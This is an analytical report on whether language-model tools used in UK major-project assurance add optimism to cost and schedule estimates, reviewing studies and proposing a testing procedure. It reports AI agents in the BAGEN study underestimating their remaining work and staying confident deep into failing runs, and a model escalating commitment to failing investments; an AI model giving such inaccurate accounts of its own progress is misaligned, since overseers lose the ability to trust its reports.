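NISTA hasn't published a comparison of its ratings with final costs, but researchers have tested similar ratings against results in foreign aid. World Bank project managers evaluate their own completed projects, and the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviews each evaluation and scores the project on a six-point scale. *Minding the Gap* (Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon, 2023) used ratings from the Bank and seven other donors in 183 countries. The Independent Evaluation Group published the paper, so its criticism came from inside the system that produces the ratings.

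The researchers asked whether better-rated projects were followed by better national results, such as lower infant mortality or higher school enrolment, after allowing for differences between countries. In health, education, energy, and water and sanitation, the ratings added almost no information about these results. They were informative only in fiscal management, where the result measured was tax revenue as a share of the economy.

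One could object that national figures are too crude a test. A donor could build an excellent clinic, and deserve its high rating, without visibly changing a country's infant mortality. Goldemberg and colleagues reply that the amount of aid had a small measurable effect in all five sectors, so the same data could detect some effects of aid. This answers only part of the objection, because a sector's total aid is much larger than most single projects. They also suggest that the ratings are weak because the score depends mainly on whether a project met its own stated objectives. A team can improve its chances of a high score by setting modest objectives, much as the railway's owner can earn a green rating after a budget reset.

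They then left the ratings aside and trained models to predict whether a country's results in a project's sector would be better than expected five years after the project ended. The models were trained on 1,311 World Bank projects, keeping 146 for testing. The inputs included loan size, how the budget was divided, and the wording of project documents, which a language model converted into numbers so that similar texts had similar values. The researchers used these numbers to measure how far a project's stated objective differed from the typical one in its sector. They took this difference as a sign that staff had adapted the project to the country.

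The best models scored almost 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one project that did better than expected and one that did worse, such a model would pick the better one nearly 70% of the time. The document features contributed most to this modest success, and the ratings were unimportant even when the researchers included them.

Aid projects differ from British railways, and a score given after completion differs from a warning during construction. The researchers also point out that the models learned associations, so adding local names to a project's objectives won't improve it. The study is still a good reason to check NISTA's ratings against final costs and dates before using them as labels. In the journal version, Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon also report suggestive evidence that the text of reviews written after completion may predict results even though the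 ratings don't. Reviewers may have described problems in their reports that a six-point score was too coarse to record.

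## Do language models that read planning documents inherit the planners' optimism?

A written report can contain a warning that a colour or score leaves out, which is a good reason to have a language model read the documents. NISTA has built a tool that does this for its reviewers. But the project's own team wrote most of those documents, and it may have left out awkward facts or described others too favourably. The model could also have its own optimism bias, in which case it would assess even a neutral business case too favourably.

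### From 150 documents to a list of questions

According to NISTA's *Scout*, a review team may have to read up to 150 documents about one project, which takes days. NISTA's tool, first called Scout and now Assure Assist, can go through thousands of documents in minutes.

An early version of the code is public, and the Cabinet Office's *IPA scout* describes how it works. A user chooses the gate and loads the project's documents and a list of criteria for that gate. A language model assesses the project against each criterion, and the program saves the results for reviewers to browse. In NISTA's version, the criteria come from NISTA's review handbooks. The tool puts the most important findings first and links them to specific pages, so a reviewer can check the original wording.

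At the imaginary railway's Gate 2 review, one criterion might be whether the team has investigated the main risks on the site. The tool could report that the papers include a tunnelling schedule but no borehole results. Reviewers might then add ground conditions to their lines of enquiry, the subjects they pursue in interviews. NISTA intends the tool to support its assessors, who still hold the interviews and agree on the rating.

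The handbooks should work against optimism. NISTA's *Guide to Preparing an Assurance Review Report* asks review teams to focus primarily on risk, so a tool that follows it starts by looking for problems. An official who asks a general chatbot to summarise a business case doesn't tell it to focus on risk. Assure Assist also produces questions, which are safer than conclusions because a question doesn't commit anyone to the promoters' answer.

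### Accurate compared with what?

Government Project Delivery, the civil service's profession for people who run projects, reports that the tool had finished testing by June 2025, with 92.5% accuracy in identifying appropriate lines of enquiry, and is now ready for reviews of the government's major projects. An earlier post by Government Project Delivery (2025) put the accuracy at over 90% "in mimicking human judgement" and reported that review teams needed half as long to prepare. The tool is accurate in the sense that it agrees with reviewers, but neither accuracy figure measures its output against projects' final costs or completion dates.

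Even as a measure of agreement, 92.5% is hard to interpret, because Government Project Delivery doesn't say what it counted. A tool that found 37 of the reviewers' 40 lines of enquiry would score 92.5%, even if it also proposed 200 pointless ones. It would get the same score if the reviewers approved 37 of its 40 proposals, even if it had missed the most important question.

Agreement between the tool's questions and the reviewers' may also depend on whether the review was live or already concluded when the tool was tested. The Analysis Function's *Unlocking the potential of major projects' data, HM Treasury* reports that NISTA tried the tool in reviews of 11 major projects. Apolitical's *The Teal Book wins HM Treasury's Innovation of the Year Award* describes tests with six departments, on both live and recently concluded reviews. In a concluded review, the reviewers may have chosen their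 questions before the tool produced any. In a live one, reviewers who read the tool's list first may adopt it, so agreement could rise without the tool improving.

*i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), from the government AI team that developed Scout with NISTA, defines quality as accuracy compared with a person doing the same task. It acknowledges that if the person's work counts as 100%, no tool can do better. If the railway's reviewers never thought to ask about wet sand, for example, a tool that raised it could score lower than one that also missed it.

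Still, agreeing with reviewers is much better than agreeing with promoters, because reviewers come from outside the project and are there to challenge it. But if reviewers tend to be too lenient, the tool will tend to be lenient as well, and a higher accuracy score would only mean that it matched their judgments more closely. To find out whether the tool spots trouble, testers would have to check whether its questions covered what later went wrong.

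If reviewers use the saved days to interview site engineers, they will learn things that no document contains. If departments shorten reviews instead, reviewers will have read less of the evidence themselves and asked no more questions than before.

### What the documents leave out

A model cannot link a finding to a page if nobody wrote the information down. The handbooks help with some omissions, because comparing the documents with a checklist that includes a ground survey will reveal that the survey is missing. They help less when a risk register lists forty plausible risks but omits the wet sand, because the register looks complete and contains nothing false.

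The evaluation offices of four international climate funds hired the consultancy KPMG to test AI outside infrastructure, on 191 reports evaluating forestry projects. For KPMG's *Piloting AI in Climate Change Evaluations* (2026), a language model extracted passages that judged a project and labelled each one positive or negative. About 82% of the 11,564 passages it found were positive.

| Criterion | Findings | Positive |
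|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the country's needs and policies | 1,081 | 96% |
| Fit with other climate-fund projects | 467 | 85% |
| Achieving intended outcomes | 5,961 | 83% |
| Attracting other funding and growing | 1,330 | 82% |
| Long-term impact | 977 | 85% |
| Likelihood that results will last | 1,748 | 66% |

On relevance, 1,039 of the 1,081 findings were positive. The instructions, rather than bias in the model, could explain much of this. KPMG told the model to record a finding on relevance only where the report explicitly stated that the project matched a need or a policy, and to ignore background facts, such as employment figures, without such a statement. An evaluator's statement that a project supported the national forest plan therefore counted as a positive finding, but the model had nothing to record if local people had no use for the project and the evaluator didn't mention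 it.

The model could therefore follow its instructions perfectly and still produce an overly positive total. KPMG makes a similar point, saying that the evidence describes the evaluation reports and not necessarily the forestry projects. The model did record criticism where evaluators had written it down, since a third of the findings on whether results would last were negative.

The definitions also added some optimism. A passage counted as a positive finding on impact if it said that a project was *likely* to have an impact. KPMG notes that reports commonly described the effects on communities' ability to cope with climate change as "emerging or likely", because so little time had passed since the projects ended. A reader who sees that 85% of impact findings were positive could easily assume that all of those impacts had already occurred.

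It is unclear how much the model's own errors contributed. KPMG planned for human evaluators to repeat the AI's steps and compare the results, but its detailed account of the difficulties is in a separate note that isn't public. KPMG does disclose that the model couldn't count its findings reliably, so the team had to add another round of labelling and do the sums in a spreadsheet.

These documents were evaluations, some of them by outsiders, and many covered finished projects. Planners have more reason to be positive in a business case, since its purpose is to obtain money. If an official asked a model to list everything in the railway's business case about whether the town needs a railway, nearly all of it would be favourable. The list would be an accurate summary but very weak evidence that the town needs one.

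### How far does one favourable sentence move a model?

Promoters can also include a fact but describe it favorably. The closest test of this is *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), from the company Holistic AI and University College London. Cho and Koshiyama wrote short descriptions of uncertain situations, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop deciding whether to sell online, and asked language models how likely a given outcome was. They then added one sentence and asked again.

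A single sentence had a large effect on the estimate, and a business case contains hundreds of sentences. A favourable sentence raised the estimate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and an unfavourable one lowered it by 7 to 10. The gap between the two versions was 20.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the only two models in this part of the study.

Some of the movement was surely reasonable, however. One favourable sentence said a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, and its unfavourable counterpart said the founder had never run a startup. A sensible person would also change their estimate after reading either sentence. Because the situations were invented, nobody knows how large the change should have been. For planning documents, it would be more useful to test whether a model also responds to empty praise, such as a claim that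 the railway's board has full confidence in a robust and mature schedule. Cho and Koshiyama's example sentences can't show this because they contain information.

Another of their experiments is more worrying for anyone who wants a model to weigh a lot of evidence. They gave five models evidence that grew steadily stronger in one direction, so the probability should have moved the same way at each step. In English, 28% to 33% of the comparisons went the wrong way. If this carries over to construction, a model told of a second wet borehole might sometimes rate the tunnel's chances higher than it did after the first. These errors wouldn't always favour promoters, but officials couldn't rely on the model's estimate to fall as bad news accumulated.

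### Are fourteen of sixteen models optimistic?

*OptimismBench* is mainly an attempt to measure a model's own tilt. For each of 60 situations, Cho and Koshiyama asked a model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100. They call the discrepancy skew:

skew = probability of success − (100 − probability of failure)

Suppose a model's answers to two separate questions put the railway's chance of opening on time at 60% and its chance of opening late at 50%. The second answer implies a 50% chance of opening on time, so the skew is 60 minus 50, or +10. If the answers had been 60% and 40%, the skew would be zero.

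Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average skew, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. These ranged from +4.2 to +16.6, and GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the highest. The other two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had a negative skew, which Cho and Koshiyama call pessimistic.

The labels are misleading because the formula treats the two answers identically. Rearranged, it is the probability of success plus the probability of failure, minus 100. A planner who gives a hopeless railway a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure is optimistic but has a skew of zero. A model that gives it a 60% chance of each has a skew of +20, although overstating the chance of failure is not optimistic. Skew shows whether a model tends to raise the probability of whichever outcome the question mentions.

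Cho and Koshiyama publish both answers for six models, so readers can check this. The last column below averages each model's success answer with the chance of success implied by its failure answer.

| Model | Success question | Failure question | Skew | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
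| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The models hardly differ on this measure. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which count as optimistic, gave success a slightly lower chance than Sonnet 4.6, which counts as pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama concede part of this when they say that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both answers, which they distinguish from true optimism, but they keep it among the fourteen.

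An average near 50 doesn't show that a model is unbiased either. If only 30% of such ventures succeed, a model that gives them a 47% chance is too optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama chose situations with no known answer, so their test can measure a model's consistency but not its accuracy.

The results show that the wording of a question matters, and a promoter could exploit this. When asked about success, GPT-5.4 gave it a 54% chance on average. When asked about failure, its answers implied a chance of success of about 45%. A promoter who wanted the higher number would ask GPT-5.4 whether the railway will open on time. With Sonnet 4.6, the promoter would ask whether the railway will be late, because questions about failure implied a 51% chance of success and questions about success got 43%.

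Some of the situations are close to public planning, such as converting a bus route to rail and charging drivers to use congested roads. GPT-5.4 had a skew of +11.0 on the ten policy situations and +13.7 on the ten about projects at work, both above its overall average. But each description is only a few sentences long. A model that reads 150 documents has much more information, including the promoters' own forecasts.

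### Base rates, warnings and requests for advice

The skew disappeared when the question included a base rate. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 15 such items, some about dice and cards and others about situations like a university course that admits 25% of its applicants. Every model reported the stated figure, so the two answers were consistent.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give a model the record of past overruns, but it is a very easy test. The models only had to repeat a number or do simple arithmetic, and the items with a base rate included nothing that would tempt them to ignore it. The hard part in planning is to keep relying on the base rate while reading a hundred pages on why this project is different. Kahneman's colleague on the curriculum team knew how long other teams had taken and still forecast 30 months or less.

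Warning the model about optimism helped less. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to about 46, and they say this removed only about a third of its skew. They tested the warning on only one model, and a lower average isn't quite the same as a smaller skew, because a model may lower all its estimates without making them more accurate.

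The results also changed when the researchers asked the models for advice. In a small trial with seven models and ten situations, each model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it recommended acting and, separately, the alternative. Six of the seven now had a negative skew, from −13 to almost −70, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution. By their formula, though, GPT-5.4's score of −37 means that its two ratings added up to only about 63, so it recommended neither option strongly. An official who asked such a model whether to approve the railway might get a hesitant answer, and an equally hesitant one if they asked whether to reject it.

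A department can't assume that its next model will behave like its current one. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This training lowered the skew of all five Qwen models (made by Alibaba) by 6 to 16 points and raised the skew of all four Llama models (made by Meta) by 15 to 41 points. Skew also varied almost five times as much between models as between languages. Developers have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with newer models, so the individual scores are out of date.

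### Models that underestimate their own work

Stronger evidence of something like planners' optimism comes from tasks with a known result. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can estimate how much work they have left. Five models were given a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required several searches, software faults to repair, and a simulated warehouse to manage for 24 weeks. For the warehouse, the models had to keep track of money, time and storage space. For the other tasks, the resource was the amount of text the model would generate.

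Each model first did the task while the researchers recorded what it used. They then replayed the record to the same model, stopping after every step to ask how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The researchers could then compare each answer with what the model had used after that point in the original run.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates were too low more often than too high. The ranges were also unreliable. In the warehouse task, the closest of the four to managing a project, the estimated range contained the true figure 17% to 50% of the time, depending on the model.

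The models were slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task achievable more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their confidence dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. This would be a serious fault in a delivery monitor. A minister who learns only after 80% of the money is spent that the railway can't be finished within budget has few options left.

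When the models did warn of failure, the warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would cut the text generated in failed runs by 28% to 64%, and lower the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. So a model's statement that a task can't be finished deserves much more weight than its continued confidence.

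A simple projection, which assumed that each remaining step would cost the average of the steps so far, often forecast cost about as well as the models. A standard formula did similarly well in the Slipstream benchmark. The models were usually better than the projection at forecasting storage space.

None of this shows that a model would underestimate the cost of a tunnel. The models were forecasting their own work, and the researchers gave them the history of one run but not the results of earlier runs. The models therefore took the inside view and made the mistake people usually make when they do. A model that reads a planning document is judging somebody else's plan, and its training text may have included the final costs of many real tunnels. The result applies more directly to an AI agent that plans its own work or reports on its own progress.

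### Would a model keep funding a failing project?

People often keep paying for a failing project because they have already spent so much on it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested whether one language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, does the same. They ran 6,500 trials based on a classic experiment in which an executive divides research money between two parts of a company.

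When it decided alone, the model made more sensible choices than people usually do. It chose a division to receive $10 million, was shown how that division had performed, and then split another $20 million. It gave its original choice an average of $14.4 million after good results and only $4.7 million after bad ones. When it acted as an adviser and a vice-president wanted to put more money into a division that had done badly, it supported the plan in none of 500 trials.

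The model did much worse when it discussed the decision with a second copy of itself than when it decided alone. The two copies exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment before deciding. They stuck with the failing division in 46.2% of trials when one copy was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals.

The exact percentages are doubtful. For the average share of money given to one of the divisions, Barkett and colleagues report the same two figures, 46.2% and 99.2%, but an overall average of 48.7%. Two groups of almost equal size with those averages would average about 73% overall. The analysis probably contains an error, which could affect the escalation rates too.

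In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years. The executive's share options depended on that division, which was declining while its rival improved. The executive was also getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. With $50 million to divide, the model gave the failing division 69% on average, and at least 60% in 97% of the 2,000 trials. The researchers didn't test the same company without the personal troubles, so they can't say which pressure mattered. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the earlier experiment, in which the model gave its failing choice less than a quarter of the money.

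Assure Assist has the adviser's role, which was the safest in the study, and has no past decision to defend. A project's own staff might give a model a much riskier role. Suppose the railway's senior responsible owner tells a chatbot that it has led the line for ten years, that its reputation depends on the opening, and that it must now assess the case for another £300 million. This prompt would be similar to the one in the last experiment. Government Project Delivery has launched a library of prompts for project staff, which should exclude prompts like this.

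### When AI also writes the plan

NISTA's data team has also experimented with using AI to write project plans. Grindlay describes Cub, a prototype the team built in one day at a government hackathon in April 2026. A user gives it a project initiation document, an early paper that sets out what a project is for, and any notes on scope. Cub turns these into a full plan with a task board, a way to track costs and staff, and a risk register. It follows the Teal Book, the government's guide to running projects, and can also draw on news about similar projects already under way.

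Cub won the hackathon. The judges scored teams on criteria including innovation, testing and plans for future development, and could not know whether Cub's plans would prove realistic. Cub is only a prototype, but it raises the question of what a review is worth when AI both writes and reads the documents.

A language model could help planners notice risks they have missed. The railway's engineers left out the wet sand because they had never tunnelled in that valley. A language model might well add "unexpected ground conditions" to the register because so many documents about tunnels mention them. It would be less likely to challenge the main figures. If the initiation document gives £1 billion and five years, the model will probably build its plan around those numbers.

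An AI tool that reviews planning documents could mistake repetition for support. If the initiation document and the schedule both give five years, and the budget matches, the tool would report that the documents are consistent, but they would agree because all three are based on one person's guess. If the same language model wrote and reviewed the plan, it would also tend to overlook the same risks both times.

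Reviewers would also lose a clue. A thin risk register now suggests that the team hasn't thought hard about risk, but once any team can produce a thorough one in minutes, reviewers will be able to infer little from it about the team. The models that Goldemberg and colleagues trained on World Bank documents relied on differences in wording between projects, and those differences would shrink if the same software wrote every document. Reviewers might not notice the change, given that nPlan's experts couldn't tell its generated schedules from real ones.

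The problem would be even worse if language models rated machine-written text more highly than human writing. Teams that used AI to write their plans would then get easier reviews than teams that planned identical projects without it. NISTA could check this by running Assure Assist on a plan in the engineers' own words and on an AI rewrite that keeps every fact the same. If the lines of enquiry differed, the tool would be responding to the style. In the meantime, a reviewer may learn more by asking the site engineer to explain the risk register than by reading it.

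## How can an AI risk assessment be built and tested so that it does not add optimism?

Adding one favourable sentence or rewording the question can raise a language model's estimate by more than ten points. Officials can't remove these weaknesses from a model they have bought, but they can control what information it gets, what they ask it, and how far its answer may change the forecast. The procedure below starts from past overruns and allows the AI's estimate to differ from them only as far as its track record justifies. The evidence comes from separate studies of the individual steps, mostly outside infrastructure.

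### Choose the reference class first

Officials outside the project team should choose the reference class and write down its full distribution of overruns before anyone gives the model the promoters' business case. A model that has already been given the business case may pick a class with smaller overruns. The choice of class can matter more than anything the model produces later. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) ranks 23 types of project by mean cost overrun, using data on 11,011 projects. Solar power has the lowest mean, 1%, and about 2% of solar projects overran by more than 50%. Nuclear waste storage has the highest mean, 233%.

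Promoters of novel projects may object that no suitable reference class exists. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a Swedish official who faced this problem when he had to decide how much to charge the nuclear industry for dismantling its reactors and storing the waste, which hardly anyone had done before. His consultants had estimated a lower risk of overrun than Flyvbjerg's group had found for ordinary transport projects, which made no sense for a job lasting decades. The official used the transport figures as a minimum, to be adjusted as better data arrived.

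Planners of fusion power plants have a similar problem. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), the British STEP programme combines data from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport projects. Choosing which projects belong in such a mixture still requires judgement, so whoever chooses should do so before seeing the uplift each choice would produce.

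### Hide the promoter's figure

Someone should remove the promoter's cost estimate from the documents before the model reads them, because telling the model to ignore it isn't enough. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on questions that came with an "expert" figure. The figure still influenced the answers when the models were told to disregard it, and asking for step-by-step reasoning or reflection didn't solve the problem. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning helped more than other remedies, but none removed the effect.

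A model can't be anchored by a number it never receives. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this principle in which two models had a tool for sending a question to a copy of themselves with race and gender removed. When told to ignore race and gender, the models used the tool in only 30% and 24% of cases. A department should therefore have staff or separate software remove figures that could anchor the model, instead of leaving that decision to the model.

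Keeping the cost estimate from the model takes some care, because a business case repeats its headline figure in many forms. A model given the cost per mile and the length of the line, for example, can work out the total. But it doesn't need the total to judge whether a railway looks more or less likely to overrun than others in its class. It can use the borehole results, the state of the design and the missing permits to suggest a percentage, which officials then apply to the estimate themselves. They can also show the model the estimate afterwards and ask again, to see how much its answer changes.

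### Ask about failure and about what is missing

Officials should ask the AI for the chance that the railway will stay within a given budget and, in a separate session, for the chance that it will exceed that budget. They can subtract the second answer from 100% to get another estimate of the chance of staying within budget, then average the two estimates. If the estimates differ widely, officials should not read much precision into either.

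*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) shows that asking a question in only one form can mislead. GPT-5.4 got 63.5% of yes-or-no questions right in one form, but only 39.7% when the researchers altered them to reverse the correct answer. After a correction for its tendency to say yes, its accuracy was 49.9%, no better than chance. Other models tended to say no. Asking each question both ways deals with this tendency, but it can't correct an error common to both answers, such as underestimating how hard tunnels are to build.

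Asking a model for more numbers may not make its estimates more accurate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which asking models to weight several candidate estimates raised their average error by 2.75 percentage points on probability problems with known answers. Having the models work through a short calculation brought them close to the right answer. Ordinary software can handle tasks that are only arithmetic, such as averaging the two answers above.

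The model should also list what the documents leave out. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were 88% confident on average but only 79% accurate, and that their overconfidence grew as questions got harder. People become less overconfident when they think about what information they lack. The paper suggests that similar reflection might help models, but doesn't test this.

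Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend a related exercise called a premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. For a railway, before showing the model the business case, officials could ask it to list what went wrong on finished lines in the reference class and which document would have revealed each problem. The model would then look for those documents. This is more likely to expose missing borehole results than asking whether the risk register looks complete. The list should go to the reviewers, who can ask the team for any missing documents.

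### Do debiasing prompts work?

Telling the model to avoid bias would be much simpler. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 37 ways of improving a plain request for a forecast, using four models and 100 yes-or-no questions about events up to the end of 2024. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

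In the main analysis, none of the 37 prompts significantly improved on the plain request. Warnings about overconfidence and anchoring changed the score by 0.001 or less. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a probability as evidence arrives, worsened the score by 0.030.

A simpler and less reliable analysis found small gains from three prompts. The two about how often similar events happen improved the score by 0.016 and 0.019. Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the most promising prompts and added two reasoning models. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, they found that no combination beat the plain request.

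These models are now old, and the questions were mostly about the next few weeks, so the result may not hold for a current model assessing a ten-year railway project. The models also had to supply their own base rates, whereas officials who follow the procedure give the model a real distribution of overruns. The models that Cho and Koshiyama tested used a base rate correctly when the question stated one.

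Debiasing instructions can also reduce accuracy. *CogBias* (2026) reports that they raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on tests of framing, where the wording of a question changes the answer, but lowered it by 13.4 points on tests of the halo effect, where one good quality influences the judgment of everything else. A department that adds a warning about optimism should check whether the forecasts improve.

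Retraining a model can work better than instructing it. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) studied a model that overreacted to recent changes in a series of numbers. Training it further on about 30,000 examples paired with the correct forecast almost eliminated the overreaction on series it hadn't seen, and cost only a few hundred dollars. The obstacle for infrastructure is a shortage of data. The researchers could use a formula to generate as many examples and correct answers as they needed, but even the worldwide collection above has only 11,011 projects across 23 types.

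### How much weight should the AI get?

Take a railway that its promoters estimate at £4 billion. Its reference class suggests an uplift of 40%. The AI reads the documents, finds thorough ground surveys and a nearly complete design, and suggests 10%. Officials can combine the two in much the same way as a class average and a human forecaster's own estimate, with a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

uplift = class uplift + w × (AI's uplift − class uplift)

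With a weight of 0.3, the AI's reading takes 9 points off the 40%, leaving 31%.

| Weight on the AI | Uplift | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | £5.60 billion |
| 0.3 | 31% | £5.24 billion |
| 0.8 | 16% | £4.64 billion |
| 1 | 10% | £4.40 billion |

This weight has to come from testing the AI on past projects. Suppose that for some completed railways, the AI suggested an uplift 30 points below the class uplift, and those railways overran by 9 points less than the class on average. The weight would be 9 divided by 30, or 0.3. In practice, a statistician would fit a line through all the projects. If those railways had overrun as much as the rest of the class, the weight would be zero and the budget would stay at £5.6 billion.

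If officials read the same AI report but assume a weight of 0.8 because it is detailed and persuasive, the budget falls to £4.64 billion, £600 million less than the record supports.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, advise researchers to check a model's output against a small sample of trusted measurements and use the errors to correct the rest. This supports basing the weight given to an AI risk assessment on how well the model performs in tests. In their examples, changing the model or the wording of the prompt could reverse a finding, so test results justify that weight only for the model and prompt tested. An upgraded model should be tested again before its assessments are given weight.

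As with a human forecaster, the weight alone doesn't correct for a habit of guessing too low. Suppose the AI suggested 25% on average for past railways that overran by 40%. Its 10% for the new line is only 15 points lower than its usual estimate. The adjustment should be 0.3 times 15, or 4.5 points, which gives an uplift of 35.5% and a budget of £5.42 billion. Without this correction, officials would cut another £180 million from the budget only because the AI is usually optimistic about railways.

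A short record gives only a rough estimate of the weight. If the AI's suggestions vary about as much as real overruns do, a weight of 0.3 measured on 25 projects has a standard error of about 0.2, so the true weight could easily be zero. Halving that error takes more than 90 projects. A new tool should start with a weight of zero, and a tool with a short record should get less than its measured weight.

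The AI also should not narrow the range of possible costs much. The British P80 uplift for rail was 57%, 17 percentage points above the P50. On the same assumption, an AI that deserves a weight of 0.3 reduces the spread of likely overruns by only about 5%. The railway's P80 uplift would then be roughly 47%, giving a budget of £5.9 billion.

### A fair test

Testers should give the AI only the information that officials had when they approved the project. If they test it on a railway approved in 2015, they should train it only on projects that had finished by then. They should exclude a line approved in 2010 and finished in 2020, because nobody knew its final cost in 2015.

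Testers also need a separate set of projects for choosing the weight. Gao and colleagues split their share-price data by date. They trained on 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to choose when to stop training, and tested on 2016 to 2024. Infrastructure testers could set the weight using projects from a middle period and leave the newest projects unused until the final test.

Testing on recent projects can make optimistic forecasts look accurate, because only some of those projects will have finished. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that limiting a test to questions already settled can reveal information about the answers. Suppose a government approved ten railways in 2018. By 2026, six have opened with an average overrun of 20%, and the four still under construction will eventually overrun by 90%. A forecast of 20% would look perfect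 if tested on the six, although the average for all ten will be 48%. Testers should choose approval years early enough that nearly every project has finished, and report cancelled projects separately.

The AI should forecast the whole distribution of costs, so that testers can use a measure such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Testers must also score reference class forecasts for the same projects, made from the same estimates, a comparison that nPlan's test did not include. They should score the weighted forecast too. If the weighted forecast doesn't score better than the reference class forecast alone, the department has no reason to let the AI change its budgets, though reviewers may still find the AI's list of missing documents useful.

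Testers should also check P80 coverage, the share of projects that finish within their P80. An AI could get about the right coverage by giving every railway the P80 for its class, without distinguishing between projects, so the score for the whole distribution matters too. Coverage is most informative among the projects whose uplift the AI reduced. If only 60% of those finish within their P80, the AI is adding optimism, even if overall coverage is close to 80%.

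### When the model already knows the ending

A language model that reads the Edinburgh tram's original business case may already have learned from news reports that the tram opened late and over budget. Testers can't solve this by instructing it to ignore that information. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions about events before and after their training data ended. The models did much better on the earlier events. Telling them to use only what people knew before 2023 closed only 48% of the gap.

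The model's explanation won't reveal the problem either. When the models in that study explained their reasoning, over 98% of the explanations contained no sign of later knowledge, yet the gap remained. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, probably because the press covers politics heavily. An assessment of a notorious railway is therefore likely to contain more leaked knowledge than one of an ordinary bypass.

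Even a vague memory of a project's outcome can inflate the test results. Suppose a forecast made without any such memory gives a railway a 20% chance of overrunning by more than half, and it does. The Brier score is 0.64. If memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, from 20% to 60%, the score falls to 0.16, which removes three-quarters of the error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the general rule that moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the error.

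They also show that leakage helps most when an outcome was surprising and widely reported. The most notorious overruns were both, so a leaky test would make the AI look especially good at spotting the disasters officials most want to avoid.

A common check for leakage, where a model has memorised answers from its training data, is to compare its scores on questions settled before and after that data ended. Zhang and Stadie found this unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after training, so none could have memorised an answer, but four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Training data contains more information about the period close to its end, and the check can't separate this legitimate advantage from leakage. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff date, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have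 seen the answers. Both methods need many dated outcomes, and few are available for infrastructure projects.

Other precautions are only partly effective. Paleka and colleagues found that searches limited to old web pages still returned later information, and that models sometimes know about events after their official cutoff. They consider a model's release date a safer limit than the official cutoff. Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing on confidential documents, which can't have been in the training data. For a railway, this would hide the business case from the model but not the outcome, since newspapers would have reported the final cost.

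### Forecasts registered in advance

The surest way to prevent leakage is to forecast projects that aren't finished, which Paleka and colleagues call the gold standard. Before approval, the department would deposit the AI's full forecast distribution with an outside body, together with the model version, the prompt and the documents it read. Registering every forecast also stops a vendor from publicising only the successful ones.

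Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested forecasts for 30 technology projects while they were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Models compared every pair of projects and predicted which would raise more. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final one, compared with 0.04 to 0.45 for the human forecasters. This is good evidence that a language model can forecast real ventures without knowing the results. But ranking is easier than budgeting, because an AI could rank ten railways correctly by cost and still underestimate the cost of each by half.

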